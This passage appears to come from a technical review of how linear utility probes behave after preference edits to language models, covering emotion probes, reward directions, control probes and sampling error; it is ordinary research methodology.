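With correct labels, $d'$ on new news texts reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 for random labels and 0.04 for the unrelated question. It also rose to 2.18 on newspaper articles from another source and to 1.39 on textbook summaries. On short chat messages it fell to −0.58, worse than with random labels. The features that mark AI writing in news don't mark it in chats, and the model's answers about the chats followed a probe that Laubrock had fitted on news in the base model. Probes at the text's tokens changed little.

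This experiment resembles the assembly edit in the ways that matter most for a probe. In both, the model reads a text and a question, chooses between two fixed answers, and is trained with a loss on the answer itself. The added judgments were also few enough that a small change in the readout could plausibly explain what the model learned. If a forced-choice edit works the same way, a probe on the outcome's own tokens will still give the old utilities after the model's choices change. This is the best experimental support so far for the readout account of the assembly edit.

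Laubrock's experiment differs from a preference edit in important ways. The correct labels followed a distinction that was easy to detect in the text, since classifiers based on word frequencies separated the newspaper articles almost perfectly. A new ranking of 373 outcomes, by contrast, may not match anything the model already represents. Laubrock's model also judged one text at a time, and its answers before training were close to chance, so the training didn't have to reverse a firm preference. He also used LoRA, while Mazeika and colleagues trained nearly all the weights.

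In the chat result, training connected the model's answers to a direction that already existed in the base model but had barely influenced them. A probe fitted to that direction before training predicted the new answers. This suggests that an edited model's choices might be readable with a probe fitted before the edit to something other than the model's old utilities, such as the utilities of a prompted persona.

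### Emotion probes and the mean activation

Very high agreement between two models' emotion probe readings can be misleading. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) built directions for 171 emotions in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, using the average activations on stories about each emotion. He applied the chat model's directions, unchanged, to both the base and the chat model as they read 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. He then averaged each model's readings over the dialogues to get one number per emotion.

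These 171 numbers had a correlation of 0.997 between the base and chat models at 2 billion parameters, and 0.999 at both 9 billion and 27 billion. When Hollowell subtracted each model's mean activation before taking the readings, the correlations fell to 0.833, −0.121 and 0.954.

The reason is easiest to see with plain weighted sums (he used cosines, but the point is the same). Write $m$ for a model's mean activation and $v_e$ for the direction of emotion $e$. The reading on text $i$ is

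$$v_e^\top h_i = v_e^\top m + v_e^\top (h_i - m)$$

The first term is the same for every text but differs between emotions. Suppose it contributes 5 for joy, 2 for calm and −4 for grief in both models. Suppose also that the text-specific part contributes 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 in the base model, and −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in the chat model. The readings are then 5.2, 1.9 and −4.1 in the base model and 4.8, 2.1 and −3.9 in the chat model. They correlate at 0.999, even though the text-specific parts have opposite signs.

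The correlation of −0.121 also needs caution. With weighted sums, readings centred on the mean of the same dialogues would average exactly zero for every emotion. A cosine also divides by the length of each activation, which makes the averages nonzero, and the correlation is between those averages. Hollowell traces the disagreement in the 9-billion-parameter model to a few dimensions with high variance. The disagreement doesn't mean that the chat model had lost its representation of emotion.

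This problem doesn't affect a utility probe's correlation, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. It does matter when someone uses several probes, such as one for each of seven personas, and compares their average scores before and after an edit. Those averages could agree almost perfectly because the mean activation barely moved, even if the edit changed how the model ranks outcomes.

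### Whether new rewards use an existing direction

The labels stayed fixed in the experiments on truth and harm. *How's it going?* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) comes closer to a preference edit because its training gave value to things that had none. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to move through a maze of emoji, chosen for their lack of positive or negative associations. One emoji earned a reward, another a penalty, and a third a penalty close to zero.

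*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of evidence about pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, describes how researchers compared a model before and after maze training. To find a reward direction, they took the average activation on paths that ended at the rewarded emoji and subtracted the average on other paths. They calculated a penalty direction in the same way for the penalised emoji, and repeated both calculations on the model from before the training. After training, the reward and penalty directions were nearly opposite.

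The key test applied the trained model's directions to the untrained model. Adding the penalty direction made the untrained model express more negative sentiment, refuse more, backtrack more and report less confidence, as it had in the trained model. The untrained model had never been rewarded in the maze, so the direction must already have had these effects before training. Han and colleagues conclude that training recruits an existing representation of how well things are going for the system, relative to its goals. According to the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning. This makes the result more relevant to preference edits, which often use supervised training.

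In *functional-wellbeing*, Africa repeated the maze training on other models. In Qwen3-14B, the cosine between the reward and penalty directions fell from +0.15 after 100 training steps to −0.86 after 375. The cosine reached −0.54 in Qwen3-4B, but was +0.09 in a Llama-3.1-8B that never mastered the maze.

Part of this opposition comes from the arithmetic, because each direction subtracts an average that includes the other group. If the rewarded, penalised and neutral paths were three equally distinct groups, and the other two counted equally in each average, the cosine would be −0.5. The −0.54 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the shift from +0.15 to −0.86 during training is much stronger. The original maze study also found the opposition when it measured both directions from the neutral paths alone, where three equally distinct groups would give +0.5.

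It is less clear that the direction represents value in the sense a utility probe needs. Williams reports that its cosine with the main positive-to-negative axis of emotion directions was only 0.12. This is well above chance, since the cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.02 from zero when activations have 2,560 entries, but the two directions are still nearly perpendicular. Williams also argues that the direction could represent a judgment about whether a goal has been met. This fits the finding that it distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to maths questions. A model can represent whether its answer is correct without preferring one state of the world to another.

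Still, the finding suggests that an old utility probe's scores could sometimes change with an edit. If training moves the kayak's activation down an existing evaluative direction, and the old probe lies partly along that direction, the probe's score will fall too. Laubrock's results suggest the opposite, because the text's activations did not move and the answers changed later in the prompt. Both could happen in the same model. The maze directions came from activations recorded while the model was doing its task, so they don't show what happens when it reads about the rewarded emoji in an ordinary sentence. A researcher could test this by fitting a utility probe before the maze training, including "You receive" followed by each emoji among the test outcomes, and running the same probe again afterward.

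## When to refit the probe, and what a refitted probe shows

Refitting a utility probe straight after a preference edit will probably produce a usable probe, but it reveals little about what the edit did inside the model. It is better to measure the new utilities first, then score the old probe against them, correct its zero point and scale, and refit only if those corrections aren't enough. Gilg and colleagues did parts of this sequence for tasks, but nobody seems to have published all of it for outcomes.

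### The order of the tests

The researcher first repeats the forced choices on the edited model, with the same outcomes and prompts, and fits new utilities. These show whether the edit worked, and comparing them with the old utilities gives the utility-correlation baseline. If the new and old utilities agree as closely as two rounds of measurement on the original model do, the edit was too small to test any probe.

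Next, the researcher runs the old probe on the edited model's activations and compares its scores with both the old and the new utilities. The test outcomes should be absent from the probe's training data, and some of them also from the edit's. After putting everything on a common scale, a regression can separate the two influences:

$$s'_o = a\,u_o + b\,u'_o + k$$

Here $s'_o$ is the old probe's score for outcome $o$ on the edited model, and $u_o$ and $u'_o$ are the outcome's utilities before and after the edit. If the probe is accurate and its scores follow the edit, $a$ is near 0 and $b$ is near 1. If its scores still match the old utilities, $a$ is near 1 and $b$ is near 0. If its scores have moved halfway from the old utilities to the new ones, both are 0.5.

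The third step changes only the zero point and the scale of the scores:

$$\hat{u}'_o = \alpha + \beta s'_o, \qquad \beta > 0$$

A few dozen outcomes are enough to estimate the correction's two numbers. The correction leaves the correlation and the pairwise accuracy unchanged, but it may bring the predicted utilities close to the measured ones. If it does, the probe needed only a change of units, and its weights can stay the same. The scale $\beta$ has to be positive, because if an edit reversed every preference, a probe that still read the old utilities would appear to predict the new ones perfectly with $\beta = -1$.

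The outcomes used for this correction should resemble the ones the probe will score later. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one test set. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another, although the language models had not changed.

The last step is to fully refit the probe on the edited model, using the same layer, token and training outcomes as before. This shows whether a linear probe can read the new utilities, and the refitted probe's score is a ceiling for judging the old probe. If the refitted probe also does badly, the new utilities may be too noisy, so the researcher should check their reliability before concluding that the activations lack the information.

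Most of the compute goes to the forced choices. Once the new utilities have been estimated, refitting the probe takes only one pass through the model per outcome and a regression. A researcher who wants to know whether the old probe still works can therefore start with a smaller audit. An audit of 100 outcomes, each compared as often as Mazeika and colleagues compared theirs, takes about 1,800 pairs instead of 8,965.

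### Outcomes that moved and outcomes that did not

A single score for all outcomes can hide a probe's complete failure on the ones the edit changed. Suppose an edit gives 50 of 500 outcomes new utilities that are unrelated to their old ones but have the same average and spread, and leaves the other 450 unchanged. The old and new utilities then correlate at 0.9, so a probe that was fitted before the edit and predicts the old utilities perfectly would also correlate at 0.9 with the new ones. Its correlation would be 1 on the 450 unchanged outcomes and about 0 on the 50 changed ones.

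If the probe scores high on outcomes whose utilities did not change and low on those whose utilities did, it still reads the old preferences. Low scores on both groups suggest that training disturbed the activations more generally, since the probe fails even on outcomes whose utilities stayed the same.

Errors in the measured utilities can put outcomes in the wrong group. With a reliability of 0.94, as for Gemma's task utilities, noise alone gives the difference between two standardised measurements a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.06}$, or about 0.35. If the researcher counts every change above 0.7 as real, around 20 of the 450 unmoved outcomes will be misclassified. These outcomes will have unusually large errors, which would make the probe look worse than it is. Using one round of forced choices to sort the outcomes and another to score the probe avoids this bias.

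### Why a refitted probe's success proves little

The activation for "You receive a kayak" reflects many facts, including that a kayak is an object, that people use it on water and that it costs several hundred dollars. A probe can weight these facts in many ways. If a researcher trained a probe on the ranking of someone who hates water, it would learn to give boats low scores, probably including boats that were not in its training data. These scores would not show that the language model dislikes water.

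One study shows that a refitted probe may depend little on the training that came before it. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained linear probes on up to 500 pairs of replies, using labels from public datasets that marked one reply in each pair as better. They then used the probes to label tens of thousands of further pairs for preference training. They also compared probes on pretrained models with probes on versions that had already had preference training, refitting the probe each time.

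Across three models and three datasets, probe accuracy before and after preference training never differed by more than 2.1 percentage points, and it rose by 0.6 points on average. On the Nectar dataset, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B was right on 79.0% of pairs before training and 80.4% after. Nearly all of that accuracy was available before training, so the 80.4% alone is not evidence that training created a representation of preference.

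The same study shows that a probe can read a valuation that the model's choices don't express. When Galatolo and Beloucif prompted an instruction-tuned Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to judge the pairs, it scored between 49.6% and 50.2% on the three datasets, which is chance. Optimising the prompt barely helped. Linear probes for that model reached 57.7%, 75.3% and 62.1%. The labels come from outside the model, so the study doesn't measure the model's own utilities.

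In a counterexample from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries, the average activations for chosen and rejected replies were distinct in the pretrained model but much closer, or no longer distinct, in the aligned one. Preference training can apparently weaken a distinction that it doesn't reward. However, this result is only about the distance between averages, so a refitted probe might still separate the replies along a direction with little noise.

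The accuracy of refitted probes changed much more in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, in both directions. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 84.4% before preference training, 80.3% after the DPO method and 95.8% after KTO. These changes did not match changes in the quality of the model's answers. KTO barely changed the average score on a conversation test (6.33 before, 6.31 after). A third method, ORPO, badly damaged the model, lowering its score to 2.12, but the refitted probe was still 78.6% accurate.

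These accuracies may be too high. The researchers entered each pair twice, once as a difference between activations and once with the sign reversed, and they don't say whether cross-validation kept the two copies together. If it didn't, the scores have the same leak that inflated the first version of Kirin's study. Galatolo and Beloucif reached only 60% to 62% with a model of the same size and family and replies from the same source, UltraFeedback, but they used far fewer training pairs. The researchers also selected the probe data differently for different training methods, so part of the gain after KTO could come from easier pairs.

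### Fitting the new utilities on the original model

To measure how much of a refitted probe's success depends on the edit, a researcher can train another probe to predict the *new* utilities from the *original* model's activations, using the same outcomes, layer and fitting procedure. The original activations cannot contain anything that the edit added. This control is a proposal, since no study of utility probes seems to report it. Galatolo and Beloucif made a similar comparison, but their labels did not come from the trained model.

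Two sets of utilities and two sets of activations give four probes. The correlations below are invented to show two possible results.

| Utilities to predict | Activations | Edit changed mainly the readout | Edit changed the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Original model | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Old | Edited model | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| New | Original model | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| New | Edited model | 0.80 | 0.80 |

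The refitted probe scores 0.80 in both cases. When the edit mainly changed the readout, a probe trained on the original activations to predict the new utilities scores almost as high, so the refitted probe's score is not evidence that the model represents outcomes differently. When the probe on the original activations scores only 0.50, the edited activations must contain information about the new ranking that was missing before, or at least much harder for a linear probe to read. Measurement noise limits both probes equally because they predict the same utilities.

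The text-encoder baseline serves a similar purpose, but the original model is a closer match to the edited model because they have the same architecture and nearly the same weights.

A high score on the original activations can also come from overlap between the old and new utilities. Predicting the change in utility avoids this. If the edit only gave different weights to features that the model already represented, so that the utilities went from $w^\top h_o$ to $w'^\top h_o$, then

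$$u'_o - u_o = (w' - w)^\top h_o$$

and a linear probe on the original activations could predict which outcomes gained and which lost. If the edit instead stored a separate value for each trained outcome, no general rule would link the change to the content. A probe on the edited activations might still predict it if the model stored those values in a common format.

Gilg and colleagues already have the data to run this control on their sadist, namely the original Qwen's activations and the sadist's utilities for 1,207 tasks. If those activations predicted the utilities at about 0.7, the refitted probe's 0.71 would not be evidence that fine-tuning installed a new preference structure.

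### How this relates to control tasks

The proposal borrows its logic from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as

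$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

and found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, had low selectivity. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than those on its second, but the second layer's probes were much more selective. A comparison by accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the first layer.

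Both controls subtract a comparison score from the real one. Hewitt and Liang get the comparison score by replacing the labels, while the control for an edit replaces the activations instead. Random utilities would be less useful here because, if every test outcome is new to the probe, memorising the training outcomes doesn't help and the expected correlation is zero whatever the activations contain.

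Random utilities are still a good check for leaks. If probes trained on shuffled utilities consistently score above zero, information about the test outcomes has leaked into the training data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels ten times, and their average accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

A stricter control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this control because success depended on a state's position in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position, and the real probes beat the controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. A researcher studying utilities could shuffle them within topics. The control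 probe could then still learn that gifts rank above disasters, but not which gifts rank highest.

Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe can learn random labels is open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated their random-label test with a method that prompts the language model. The method reached 74% accuracy on random tags, about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. Representations that identify each word can support even arbitrary labels for those words. This is another reason not to assume that a valuation is the model's own because a probe can decode it.

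### How much probes differ without an edit

Two probes for the same unedited model can point in fairly different directions. When Gilg and colleagues refitted the probe without one task dataset, its cosine with the original probe ranged from 0.959 (an angle of about 16°) without the harmful requests of BailBench to 0.705 (about 45°) without the everyday instructions of Alpaca. The utilities of the remaining tasks changed much less, correlating with the original ones at 0.931 or more.

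A cosine of 0.75 between the old probe and the refitted one is weak evidence that an edit rotated anything. Tsatsos found cosines of 0.67 to 0.77 between the weights of probes for base models and those for their distilled successors, but warns that he did not measure how much two probes for the same model differ. A rotation of this size can also leave accuracy nearly unchanged.

Comparing the probes' predictions is more useful than comparing their weights. For two probes with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the same activations, the predictions correlate at

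$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. Take two uncorrelated directions with variances of 100 and 1, and probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine between the weights is −0.8, but the predictions correlate at 0.83 because nearly all of the variation lies in the direction where the probes agree. This may help explain why probes for different personas transferred on Gemma although their weights had an average cosine of only 0.09.

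To estimate how much probes vary without an edit, a researcher can refit the original model's probe perhaps 20 times on random samples of the training outcomes and measure the spread of scores and of correlations between predictions. The probe refitted on the edited model should differ from the original probe by more than this before the researcher attributes the difference to the edit.

It also makes sense to keep several old probes. After removing the original direction and the next one from Gemma's activations, Gilg and colleagues found a third direction that still predicted ordinary utilities well. It tracked the new utilities at about 0.50 under prompted personas with positive values, but at only about 0.16 under personas that inverted the default preferences. The original test set would not have revealed this weakness.

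### Sampling error

The number of test outcomes limits how small a change a researcher can detect. For roughly normal data, the standard error of a correlation $r$ on $n$ outcomes is about

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and 100 held-out outcomes, the standard error of the correlation is 0.36 divided by 9.95, or about 0.036. The 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. If the edit changed the utilities of only 30 outcomes, the interval for that group at the same $r$ runs from 0.62 to 0.90, so a study of a narrow edit needs to include extra outcomes from the affected subjects.

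The researcher should test the old and refitted probes on the same outcomes. To compare them, the researcher draws 100 test outcomes at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each outcome's utilities together with both probes' scores. They then compute the two correlations and the difference between them. They repeat the draw 1,000 times and take the range of the middle 950 differences as a 95% interval.

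Resampling in pairs matters because an outcome with a badly measured utility tends to lower both probes' correlations. If each correlation has a standard error of 0.036 and the errors are independent, the difference between the correlations has a standard error of 0.051. If the errors correlate at 0.8, that standard error falls to 0.023, small enough to clearly detect a gap of 0.06 between the probes.

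Near-copies, such as different sums of money, don't provide independent evidence, so they should enter or leave a sample as a group. The researcher should also sample moved and unmoved outcomes separately to keep their proportions fixed. Tsatsos did this with the three sources of prompts in his independent test set. The resulting intervals reflect only the choice of test outcomes, so they leave out the additional variation from refitting the probe.

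### Training on several preferences in advance

A researcher who expects an edit can try to avoid refitting the probe by training it on several prompted personas beforehand. On Gemma, training on four personas instead of one raised the mean correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71, with 2,000 tasks in total in both cases.

A likely reason is that several personas make it harder to fit the utilities from content alone. With one persona, each task has a single utility, and a probe can rely on any fact about the task that happens to predict it. With $K$ personas, the same kind of task has different utilities under different prompts. If the standardised utilities of any two personas correlate at $\rho$, the best that a probe can do from content alone is to predict the average, which gives a correlation of

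$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\rho}{K}}$$

across all the training data. For four personas and a $\rho$ of 0.2, this is 0.63. To do better, the probe has to use features that change when the preferences do.

Part of the gain may arise because the average of four personas' utilities usually predicts a fifth persona's utilities better than one persona's utilities do. With the same $\rho$ of 0.2, the utility-correlation baseline would rise from 0.20 to 0.32, about half as much as the improvement from 0.49 to 0.71. Gilg and colleagues don't report this baseline for the four-persona probe.

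For outcomes, the researcher would elicit utilities from the original model under several persona prompts, standardise each set separately because each has its own zero and scale, and fit one probe to all of them. But prompts are an easier case than edited weights. The researcher could test the probe under closer conditions by training several low-compute LoRA adapters towards different rankings, fitting the probe on all but one of the resulting models, and testing it on the last.
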